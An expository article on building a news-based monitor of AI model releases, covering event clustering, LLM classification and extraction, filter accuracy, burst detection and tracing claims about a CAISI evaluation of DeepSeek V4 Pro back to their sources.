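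Most AI monitors can probably avoid this problem because they process far fewer articles than a national media archive holds. *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (Vykhopen, Skorik et al., 2026) tested clustering methods on one day of Ukrainian news, Telegram posts and comments, 11,466 texts in all. HDBSCAN, which groups the whole day's texts from scratch, took about 13 seconds. At that speed, a monitor with 5,000 articles a day can regroup all of them every few minutes, as long as it keeps each cluster's identifier the same from one run to the next.

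Regrouping also introduces errors. HDBSCAN produced 1,063 clusters, while DenStream, a live method that updates existing clusters, produced 303. HDBSCAN may have split stories, or DenStream may have merged them. Three human judges accepted 84% of DenStream's narrative clusters (89 of 106) and 78% of HDBSCAN's (183 of 236), but this difference could well be due to chance. The judges also rated each cluster individually, so two clusters about the same story could both be accepted.

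Time limits can also fail to separate related events. The Slovenian system limits a story to ten days. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after the hosted release, so a ten-day limit would have separated the two events. If Moonshot had published the weights after a week, the articles about them would probably have joined the cluster about the hosted release.

### From clusters to event records

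The next step is to decide which event type a cluster belongs to, if any. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a comparison of ways to code news coverage, found that smaller models trained to sort texts into categories were often more reliable than large generative models on simple tasks such as judging relevance. The large models did better on complex tasks, but reached only moderate agreement with the first author's own coding. It therefore seems sensible to train a small classifier to reject irrelevant clusters and have a large model choose among the event types.

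The large model needs written rules. In the experiment by He and colleagues, short definitions alone produced roughly two-thirds of the full rulebook's improvement, and worked examples and rules for hard cases produced the rest. One of the rules for hard cases classified "promised aid" as agreement and "sent humanitarian supplies" as aid, a distinction similar to that between a planned release and a completed one. Telling the model to reason step by step did not improve on the full rulebook.

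The names of the categories also matter. When the researchers attached each category's name to another category's definition, the models performed poorly, which suggests that they relied partly on what the names usually mean. The test doesn't prove this, because some of the original names remained in the instructions, but the result is still a good reason to choose names that fit their definitions. For example, if "release" excludes models that only approved organisations can use, "general release" is a safer label.

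Extraction then fills in the record's fields. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic tasks: finding the words that signal an event, such as "resigned", and finding its participants, time and place. One event can also sit inside another, as in "the announcement of Heron 3's release", and a system that misses this could record a release that hasn't happened yet. Li and colleagues argue that fixed fields remain useful even though language models can now summarise any article, because a program can check a field much more easily than free text. It can reject a developer who is not on the actor list, or a benchmark score that does not appear in the article.

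Linking names to the actor list can be difficult, for example when an article mentions only "the Beijing start-up behind Kimi". *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for conflict news that could help in such cases. The system first uses a language model to describe the parties likely to be in the database. It then retrieves the entries closest to those descriptions, discards any that the article does not support, and assigns a role to each of the rest.

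Finally, the system checks whether it already has a record of the event. Embeddings can find a few likely matches, and then stricter rules or a language model can compare the developer, the model's exact version, the event type and the date. Comparing exact versions is necessary because reports on Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have very similar embeddings even though they concern different models.

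### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). An incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the current procedure dates from November 2024.

AIM's input comes from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. An earlier OECD post cited 150,000 sources and over a million stories a day, so the size of the stream is unclear. AIM retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and removes events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o,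 then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

The same two models next classify every article in the event by its full content, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event whose summary looked like an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. AIM drops the event if no article describes an incident or a hazard. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm. AIM chooses these articles by each outlet's ranking in its own country.

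To avoid duplicates, AIM retrieves the ten existing summaries closest to the new one by cosine similarity. The o3-mini model then decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new entry. The procedure runs once a day on events that are one to four days old, which gives newspapers time to report and Event Registry time to group the articles. The OECD warns that an article published after those four days is likely to become a separate event by mistake.

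Most of this would work for releases with different definitions, but some parts would need to change:

| Step | AIM | A monitor of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Input | News events with AI tags | News, developers' pages and model-hosting sites |
| Categories | Incident, hazard, unrelated | General release, restricted release, withdrawal, announcement, others |
| Conflicting articles | The most common label wins | A first-hand page outweighs any number of earlier articles |
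| Details | Harm, severity, people affected | Exact version, access, price, weights, benchmark claims |
| Articles to read for details | Three from highly ranked outlets | The developer's page first, then the news |
| Merging | Ten nearest summaries, then a model decides | The same, plus matching version and event type |
| Timing | Daily, on events one to four days old | Provisional record within the hour, revised for weeks |

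Voting would cause the most trouble. Suppose eight articles on Monday report that Northlake will release Heron 3 on Tuesday, and two on Tuesday report that it has done so. If all ten are in one cluster, the majority label is "announcement", even though the model is already available. AIM's categories rarely change overnight, but a planned release normally goes ahead. The four-day limit would also cause problems, because tests and reviews of a model keep appearing for weeks. A monitor should attach them to the model's permanent identifier, whatever their date.

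The OECD's page gives inconsistent figures for how many incidents or hazards AIM finds. In one place it says that about 1,000 AI events a day result in around 10, and in another that AIM detects an average of 30 a day. The figures may come from different periods, or one may count entries before merging and the other after. The difference matters for estimating how reliable such a filter is.

### Why one filter is seldom enough

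Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 events really are relevant. A cheap filter finds 90% of them and wrongly passes 2% of the other 990. A stricter filter then reads whatever is left, keeping 95% of the relevant events and 5% of the irrelevant ones. If the two filters err independently, the average day looks like this:

| Stage | Relevant events | Irrelevant events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
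| Before filtering | 10 | 990 | 1% | 100% |
| After the cheap filter | 9 | 19.8 | 31% | 90% |
| After the strict filter | 8.55 | 0.99 | 90% | 85.5% |

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the first filter on its own leaves about two false alarms for each relevant event. The strict filter removes nearly all of these false alarms while missing fewer than one relevant event every two days. If 30 of the 1,000 events were relevant, as the OECD's higher figure suggests, the first filter's precision would be 58%.

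The assumption of independence is optimistic because two filters that use similar models and read the same text tend to make the same mistakes. If the strict filter passed half of the cheap filter's errors instead of 5%, the final precision would be only 46%.

*A SPOT in the dark* describes a European Central Bank system that uses GPT-4o-mini to search *Financial Times* articles for events that could trigger a financial crisis. An economic-relevance filter cut 1.065 million articles to 654,000, and a second prompt cut these to about 146,000 that described possible triggers. A third prompt had the model rate each trigger's probability and severity, and allowed a rating of zero so that the model could reverse its earlier decision. The model rated probability at zero for 43 articles and severity at zero for 74, at most 0.1% in either case. Kellner, Lang and colleagues take this as confirmation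 that the second prompt worked well, but it could equally mean that the same model repeats its own errors when it rereads an article. Finding out which is true would require people to check a sample of the articles.

AIM does slightly better on this point because it switches from the event summary to the full articles, although all of its models come from OpenAI. A release monitor could use models from two companies and ask them different questions. For example, one could classify the event while the other looks for a sentence stating that customers can use the new model today.

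Lost recall is harder to notice than lost precision, because nobody reads the rejected events. In the example, the filter rejects about 971 events a day, and only one of them is relevant. A random sample of 100 rejected events would usually contain no misses. Checking the events that the filter came closest to accepting finds more misses, but it can't give an unbiased estimate of recall.

### How accurate detection is

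Older event databases show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* (2013) reports an accuracy of about 75% for ICEWS, as judged by trained human coders. That is close to the 80% that Wang and colleagues found for ICEWS's filtered protest records. But when Wang and colleagues compared protest counts over time with a hand-coded dataset for Latin America, the average correlation was only 0.229 for ICEWS and 0.222 for GDELT. A database can be right about most of the events it records and still track the rise and fall of protests poorly, because it misses some events, counts others twice and draws on different newspapers.

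Agreement was better for weekly or monthly totals than for daily ones, so anyone monitoring AI developers should probably trust monthly counts of releases more than daily ones. Agreement was also better on large surges, which may explain why *Machine coded events data and hand-coded data* assessed GDELT much more favourably, since it studied the Arab Spring, a period of enormous protests.

Language models are much better at extracting facts than at judging importance. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested them at Northwestern University as a first filter for a reporter who covers AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers read 20 articles and listed 75 uses of AI. OpenAI's o3 model found 72 and added 7 false ones, for a combined precision and recall score (F1) of 0.94.

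The researchers then ran o3 for a week on live articles from Google Alerts, and it extracted 274 uses from 89 articles. The reporter rated a random sample of 20 for newsworthiness from 1 to 5. Among items rated 4 or higher, both precision and recall were 0.50. Part of the drop comes from the task, since the researchers had barely agreed on newsworthiness in the first test. The sample was also small. But the model consistently overrated vague descriptions of new technology and underrated real-world impact, which would be a serious flaw in a system that reads AI companies' press releases.

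These results suggest using a language model to extract what happened and fixed rules to decide what deserves an alert. They also show that clustering the articles first would help, since the system read each article separately and 4 of the 20 sampled items were duplicates. Each run took only about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents.

A newer model can also be worse at a particular job. With the same prompt, GPT-5 produced 24 false items in the first test, while the smaller and older o4-mini produced 2. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these, but Hagar and colleagues' result is a good reason to repeat the test before switching models.

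Complete records are harder to get right than single facts. Semnani and colleagues tested extraction in 20 languages on 39,786 conflict events that regional experts had coded. Their best system without training examples, built on GPT-4o, scored 58.3% for whole records and 45.7% for linking the parties to a database. Systems trained on earlier events scored about 20 and 37 points higher, respectively. Many of the parties were obscure, such as a new Syrian militia or the women's wing of a party in Bangladesh. Linking should be much easier for frontier developers, which are few and famous, but not for their models, because each new release brings a name that the extraction model has probably never seen.

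The OECD's earlier classifier was also better at detecting incidents than at describing them. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports 89% precision and 90% recall for detecting incidents, but only 57% for naming the type of harm. Both results come from a prepared set of examples, so they don't establish the classifier's precision on live news.

Some researchers ask a language model to search for events instead of processing a stream of articles. Fan (2025), in *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and list the important events between pairs of countries in each year from 1960 to 2024. The resulting database had a matching event for 92% of 4,670 documented developments, such as wars and new alliances. An event only had to fall within a set period and show the same shift toward conflict or cooperation to count as a match. GDELT and ICEWS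 did about as well on this test, but they contain far more records.

Fan also had trained coders reconstruct 200 country-pair years without seeing the model's output. The coders' yearly scores correlated with the model's at 0.80 and with each other's at 0.76. Only 3 of the model's 856 events were fabricated. These results are encouraging for using a model to fill in a developer's past releases, and the resulting list could help test the recall of a live monitor. They are weaker evidence for live detection, because historians and journalists have had years to write about most of those events.

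### Detecting bursts

Some changes appear only in the number of articles. A sudden rise in articles about Northlake may mean that a release is near, even if no single article is convincing. But raw counts also rise as the collection grows, partly because more stories bring more false positives and duplicates, as *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) explains for ICEWS. The OECD's incident counts may be rising partly for the same reason. Dividing each day's count by the total number of articles that day removes much of this effect.

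A simple test compares the day's article count with the expected count. If articles arrive independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected count. For example, if the expected count is 5 and 14 articles arrive, the difference is 9 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the day's count is about 4 standard deviations above the expected count.

With such small numbers, the usual bell curve makes this look less likely to happen by chance than it is. The exact probability of 14 or more is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. A monitor that tests 50 developers and products every day runs 18,250 tests a year and should produce about 13 false alarms. In practice there will be more, because articles do not arrive independently. For example, one agency report can appear on ten sites within minutes. Counting story clusters instead of articles reduces this problem. Comparing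 Mondays with Mondays helps too, since newspapers publish less at weekends.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published a more careful method in 2002. It models a topic as always being in one of several states, each with its own rate of articles, and finds the sequence of states that best explains the whole series. It penalizes moves to a busier state, but not moves back, so that small fluctuations don't trigger a change of state.

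With two states, the evidence for a burst on one day is

r × ln(p₁/p₀) + (d − r) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

where d is the number of articles that day, r is the number about the topic, p₀ is the topic's normal share and p₁ is its share during a burst. Suppose that Northlake normally appears in 5 of 1,000 articles and that a burst doubles its share. A day with 14 articles then gives 4.74 points of evidence for a burst, a day with 10 gives 1.94, and a normal day with 5 gives −1.55.

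At the standard setting, the penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of days in the series, which is 5.90 for a year. A single day with 14 articles therefore does not count as a burst, although it easily passed the simple test. A single day would need 16 articles. If the day after the 14 articles has 10, the total is 6.68 and the method marks both days as a burst. Two days with 14 articles each and a normal day between them form a single three-day burst, with a total of 7.93.

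The method suits slow build-ups better than sudden announcements. It can also change its result for yesterday when today's count arrives, so the monitor should save each day's original result. A major release produces hundreds of articles, so either test will catch it. Burst detection is more useful for smaller developers and for the weeks before a launch, when the evidence consists of scattered rumours.

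### Scoring the news with a language model

Burst detection counts a passing mention the same as a detailed report. A language model can instead score how strongly each article concerns the subject. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) did this for geopolitical risk, using articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune* from 1960 to 2025.

A keyword filter first selected articles with at least one word from a broad list, such as "missile", "treaty" or "crisis", which left 4.6 million of 8.5 million. GPT-4o-mini then read the headline and first 2,000 characters of each article and scored it from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no geopolitical risk and scores near 1 meant an imminent war or a similarly severe threat. Its instructions were to give 0 to obituaries and to articles about films or anniversaries of old events, unless they mentioned current risks.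 The same rule would exclude anniversary articles about ChatGPT.

The formula for the daily index, as Iacoviello and Tong present it, is

index = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / (A × S)

where s₁ to sₙ are the day's scores, A is the number of all articles that the newspapers published that day, and S is a constant that sets the average for 1985–2019 to 100. Ten articles that mention a risk in passing, with scores of 0.2, add up to 2.0. Three detailed reports with scores of 0.9 add up to 2.7 and so move the index more. If the newspapers publish twice as many articles and the scores add up to the same total, the index halves.

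To check the scores, the researchers rated 1,050 articles themselves, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.81. Of the 315 articles that the model scored above zero, they judged 42 (13.3%) to be false positives, compared with 21% for an older keyword-based index. The model had scored all 42 at only 0.2 or 0.4, so these errors had little effect on the index. In another 4.4% of the 1,050 articles, the model gave a zero but the researchers gave a positive rating, which implies a recall of about 86% in this sample. The word list excluded very few relevant articles, since only 0.9% of 2,000 randomly chosen articles outside it received a positive score.

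The project cost about $450, or a hundredth of a cent per article. A similar index for AI developers would be cheap and could score how strongly each article reports a new capability. Iacoviello and Tong also used further prompts on articles that scored above 0.5 to identify threats to oil supplies or the countries involved. For AI news, a second prompt could identify the developer and the type of capability. Such an index would measure newspaper coverage of progress, so a company could raise it through publicity without building a better model.

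Kellner and colleagues found that four fixed levels gave more stable results than a continuous scale, and that coarser categories hid too many differences. For capability news, the four levels could be no new capability, a rumour, a developer's claim, and a result from an outside test.

Scores in a long series also have to stay comparable when the model changes. Repeating the same prompt with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the scores, with a correlation of 0.99 between runs. But GPT-4o-mini gave a positive score to 30% of the test articles, GPT-4o to 26% and GPT-5 to 33%. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 partway through a series would therefore raise the share of positive articles from about 30% to 33%, even if the news hadn't changed. To correct for this, a monitor can have both models score the same few months of articles, then adjust the new model's scores to match the old model's.

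## Checking whether a reported event is true

A large story cluster shows that many outlets found a report worth printing, but it is weak evidence that the report is true, because most of the articles may be based on a single page. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019) grouped French online news from 2013 by event and found that only 33% of the content was original. Outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in under four minutes, which left little time to check them.

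### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a report should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9.

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that, before any report, there is a 10% chance that Northlake released Heron 3 this morning, or odds of 1 to 9. An outlet would report the release 90% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the initial odds by 9 gives even odds, so the report raises the chance that the release happened to 50%.

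An exact copy would appear whether or not the first report was right. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and it changes nothing:

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One report and nine exact copies | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent reports | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Ten independent reports | 387 million to 1 | Nearly 100% |

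Most real articles fall between a copy and an independent report. Suppose each of the nine later outlets has an 80% chance of copying the first report unchecked and otherwise does its own reporting. Each article then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 (0.98 divided by 0.82), and all nine together raise the probability that the event happened from 50% to 83%. One independent report would raise it to 90%.

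### Tracing a claim to its origins

A monitor, or the person running it, can check a claim in four steps:

1. Follow the credits and links back from each article until they reach a first-hand source or run out.
2. Count the independent origins, and ignore the number of articles.
3. Grade each origin on its access (could it have known this?) and its interest (what does it gain if people believe it?).
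4. Record what remains unconfirmed, and what evidence would settle it.

Analysts need to trace each claim in an article to its origin separately, because one article can contain a fact from a government page, a quotation from an interview and a guess by the writer.

Many outlets copy without giving credit. Database researchers have studied the same problem in websites that copy each other's facts, and they detect copying mainly by looking for shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that two independent sources often agree on a true value, because there is only one, but rarely pick the same false value.

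*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives a way to calculate how strongly a shared claim indicates that one source copied another. Suppose two outlets each get 95% of their claims right, there are 50 equally likely ways to get a claim wrong, and a copier copies 80% of its claims. The likelihood ratio in favour of copying is then only 1.04 if both outlets print the same true claim, but about 800 if they print the same false one. The figure of 800 is too high for easy mistakes, such as misreading a confusing sentence, because two careful reporters could independently misread it in the same way.

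*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method stops working when the copied source is accurate, because there are no mistakes to share. A hundred accurate copies of a company's release page look the same as a hundred accurate independent reports. The survey also warns of indirect copying, in which one outlet copies a second that copied a third, and of several outlets copying the same source without seeing each other's work.

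### How one finding spread

On May 1, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a finding about DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On its web page, the first-hand source for the finding, CAISI (2026) estimated from a set of benchmarks that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap is smaller.

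Ten other web pages repeated the finding without adding a new test, so they all count as one origin for the claim about eight months.

Some of the copies are harmless. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) discloses that it has one source, which was five days old, and more outlets should do the same. Ben's Bites' *An evaluation by NIST's CAISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro lags* consists of a headline and CAISI's opening sentence. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* is mostly accurate, but it lists software engineering among the model's strongest areas. CAISI named PortBench, one of its two software engineering tests, as a test on which the model did worse than its developer's report suggested.

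Other copies changed the finding. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) appeared on an English-language news site. In the Korean outlet Digital Today, Hong credited the online outlet Gigazine instead of NIST, so that article is at least two steps from the evidence. Creati.ai, a site that promotes AI tools, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro Trails US AI Models in Government Benchmark* (2026), and AI Tools Weekly, which earns commission from its links, published *What NIST's CAISI Evaluation Found About DeepSeek V4 Pro*. *NIST Evaluation* is a set of questions and answers on a spam site. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Trails US AI by 8 Months* appeared on a site named after sports betting and on another named after casino links.

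| Claim | Where it appeared | What CAISI published |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro is the most capable model ever from a Chinese lab | Doolpa | It is the most capable Chinese model that CAISI has evaluated |
| It is 41% to 53% better than GPT-5.4 mini on cost | Hong | It costs between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark |
| 200 extra points make a task three times more likely to be solved | Hong | The odds of solving it triple |
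| It outperformed Kimi 2.6 and GLM-5.1 | AI Tools Weekly | Neither model is in the results table |
| It ranks below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | Creati.ai | None of the three is in the results table |
| The report gives no public comparative details | *NIST Evaluation* | A table compares four models on nine benchmarks |
| It is about a generation behind GPT-5 | Betting and casino sites | It performs similarly to GPT-5 |
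| It falls short in advanced mathematics | Betting and casino sites | It scored 96% or 97% on all three mathematics tests |

The errors are of different kinds. Doolpa dropped a qualification, and CAISI's own page is a little loose on the same point, because a second sentence limits the claim only to the areas tested. Hong confused odds with probability. If a model solves a task half the time, tripling its odds from 1:1 to 3:1 raises its success rate to 75%, whereas tripling the probability would give an impossible 150%. The cost error made a mixed result look like a clear win. If Gigazine's article has the same error, a monitor would have good evidence of copying even without Hong's credit.

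A detail missing from the first-hand text may still be true. Hong also wrote that V4 Pro scored about 200 points above the earlier Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is not in CAISI's text or table, but someone could have read the figure from a chart on the same page, which shows the leading US and Chinese models over time. The comparison with Kimi 2.6 and GLM-5.1 might also have come from that chart, so "unconfirmed" is the right label for it. However, the same AI Tools Weekly article expands CAISI as "Common AI Scoring Interpretation", so the article deserves very little trust.

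Creati.ai mistakenly listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which all date from 2024. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. The mistake suggests that a language model may have written the article after reading only a headline, and filled in the rest from old training data. The article also calls the agency the "Center for AI Safety and Intelligence", a name it has never had.

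### The director who was not there

The article on the betting and casino sites quotes "Dr. Lisa Chen, CAISI director". A quotation from a named official normally suggests that a reporter spoke to someone, so the article could be a second origin. A monitor should compare the quotation with the first-hand page and find out who led the agency on the day before counting the article as a second origin or calling the quotation invented.

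CAISI's page quotes no official, but news reports show that Chris Fall was the director when the evaluation came out. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), dated April 23, included the Commerce Department's statement that it had selected Fall as the next director. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reported that a NIST spokesperson confirmed his role by email. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on July 20, three months after he took over.

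It is safe to call the quotation attributed to Lisa Chen invented. In April, the department first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him within days. That confusion could explain an article naming the wrong man, but not one naming Chen. The quotation also puts V4 Pro a generation behind GPT-5, which contradicts the evaluation she was supposedly describing, and it mentions Gemini 2.0, which isn't in CAISI's table.

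The same article calls DeepSeek a Beijing company, although The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* places it in Hangzhou. It also quotes an "AI security analyst" named Mark Torres without naming his employer, so nobody can check whether he held that job. His existence remains unconfirmed, and in practice the monitor should ignore him too.

### Sources that want to be believed

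Real sources with excellent access can also mislead. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also has the strongest interest in making the model look good. It can do so without publishing a false number, by reporting only the benchmarks its model wins. If two models are equally good and chance decides which one wins on each of 20 benchmarks, each developer can expect about ten real wins to announce.

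CAISI's comparison suggests that something similar happened with V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI repeated one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, where a model must rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, the scores were 46% and 63%.

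CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them for their outcome. A monitor can do something similar by listing the benchmarks it cares about before a release and marking the ones the developer leaves out. CAISI also deserves some scrutiny, because it belongs to a government that would like American developers to be ahead, and because outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which is not public.

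A source with a stake in a claim is more believable when the claim goes against its interests. DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the leading models by about three to six months. A company has more reason to understate its lag than to exaggerate it, so the gap is probably at least three months and could be more than six.

Leaks need the same treatment. Suppose an unnamed Northlake employee tells a reporter that the company has a far stronger internal model. If Northlake is raising money, such a leak might appear 80% of the time when the model exists and 60% when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so the leak raises a prior probability of 10% to only about 13%. A leak that embarrasses Northlake would be stronger evidence, unless it came from a rival.

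The reporting on CAISI contains two examples. When Fall resigned, an unnamed Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary. The official may well have known this, but the remark also makes an abrupt departure look planned. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the White House had recently asked the agency's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story attributed this to two former officials with knowledge of the conversations. They count as independent sources only if they learned of the request separately, and both could have heard it from the same former colleague.

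| Claim | Access | Interest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro trails by about eight months (CAISI) | Ran the tests | Some | Confirmed as CAISI's finding |
| V4 Pro trails by three to six months (DeepSeek) | Knows its own model best | Strong, in a small gap | Confirmed as DeepSeek's claim |
| Fall's post was always temporary (official, to Axios) | Probably good | Strong | Unconfirmed |
| CAISI's staff informally report to the White House (two former officials, to the Associated Press) | Good, but second-hand | Unknown | Unconfirmed |
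| V4 Pro is a generation behind GPT-5 ("Lisa Chen") | None | Probably advertising income | Rejected |

The first two rows are compatible as events because each organisation did publish its figure. The monitor should store both figures, each with the name of the organisation that published it, and leave the size of the gap to a separate estimate.

### Machine-written news

An AI model wrote the DoNews item about Kimi K3.1, and newspapers now publish machine-written articles too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 as wholly or partly machine-written. The share was 16.1% in science and technology, the most relevant subject here, but only 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. Seven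 of the 200 flagged articles in a sample disclosed the use of AI.

The researchers then checked 100 articles flagged as fully machine-written and 100 that seemed to be human work. They found at least one fabricated or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Typical errors included invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong event dates, all of which would damage an event record.

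Blocking machine-written articles would leave most errors in place. Fully machine-written articles made up 5.2% of the newspaper sample and had an error rate of 41%, so those with errors were about 2.1% of all articles. Human-written articles made up 90.9% and had an error rate of 5%, so those with errors were about 4.5%. (This leaves out articles of mixed authorship, which the researchers did not check.) Machine-written articles probably account for a much larger share of errors outside newspapers. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, counted 3,006 "AI content farms", undisclosed machine-written sites that pass for human journalism, and was finding 300 to 500 more each month.

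A first-hand source can also be machine-written. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the share of releases on the distribution service PR Newswire with some AI text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. If Northlake's press office uses a chatbot to draft the announcement of Heron 3, Northlake is still responsible for what the announcement claims, and someone at the company approved it or should have. The monitor should therefore identify who published a text before checking whether AI wrote it.

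Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern across the web as a whole, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026 and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure is less certain because Pew could date only 10% to 15% of the pages. The rate on government sites was about 1%, one-tenth of the rate on .com sites, which is another reason to start from a page like CAISI's.

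These four studies are less independent than they seem. Search Engine Journal noted that the main estimates of AI text on the web all rely on Pangram in some form. NewsGuard also uses Pangram, Aerts wrote for Pangram, and some Pangram staff worked on the newspaper study. A flaw in the detector could affect every figure. There are some outside checks. A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88.2% of 1,000 newspaper articles. Pangram also flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write one.

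### Errors the monitor adds

A monitor that uses a language model can also create false facts from accurate articles. The risk is greatest when an article lacks the information needed to fill a field. For example, an article about Heron 3 may not give its number of parameters, and the language model may supply a number anyway, perhaps from a rumour or from Heron 2.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates exclude the questions each model answered correctly, so a model with a high rate may still be right more often than one with a low rate.

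For extraction, though, caution is valuable. If 60 articles leave out the number of parameters, a model that guesses 59% of the time would invent about 35 numbers, and one that guesses 4% of the time would invent two or three. Both would probably invent fewer in practice, because they have the article to work from and can be instructed to leave a field blank.

Models make a different kind of error when a task requires judgment. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Simon Mylius (2025) had Claude Sonnet rate the harm in reports from the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. People also disagree with each other. In the newspaper study, a small model's topic labels matched human judgments 77% of the time, but the two human raters agreed only 87% of the time.

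The first defence is to make the model copy out the passage that supports each field. An ordinary program can then search for that passage in the stored article and reject the field if it isn't there. This simple check catches most inventions, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real passage. In CAISI's results table, for example, the ARC-AGI-2 row has three scores for four models, because technical problems affected the run of GPT-5.4 mini. A program that loses the empty cell will move the last two scores one column to the left, giving GPT-5.4 mini the 63% that belongs to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 the 46% that belongs to V4 Pro. A search for the scores would not catch this error, because all three are on the page.

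A second model can catch some of these mistakes if it works from the original page and fills in the field without seeing the first model's answer. As with the filters, the second model should come from a different company. Mylius found it useful to rate severity in a separate step where the model sees only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. His tool also stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can find out why a rating was wrong.

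Human reviewers should read any record on which the two models disagree or that would trigger a major decision. They should also read a random sample of the records that passed every check, because otherwise nobody will notice errors that both models share. If a reviewer checks 100 of these sampled records and finds no mistakes, the error rate among all the records that passed is probably below 3%.

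None of these checks would have caught the Lisa Chen quotation, because it is in the article and any competent model would extract it correctly. Keeping rejected claims in the database, along with the reasons for rejecting them, does help. If a reviewer has already rejected the quotation from the betting site when the casino site publishes it, the monitor can match it and link the new article to the earlier decision.

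## Estimating how capable a rival's model is

An analyst can better estimate Heron 3's capability by seeing where it ranks among many earlier models given the same tests under the same conditions. A verified record of its release does not measure capability, and a single benchmark score is not enough because 82% could be the highest score yet on one test and below average on another.

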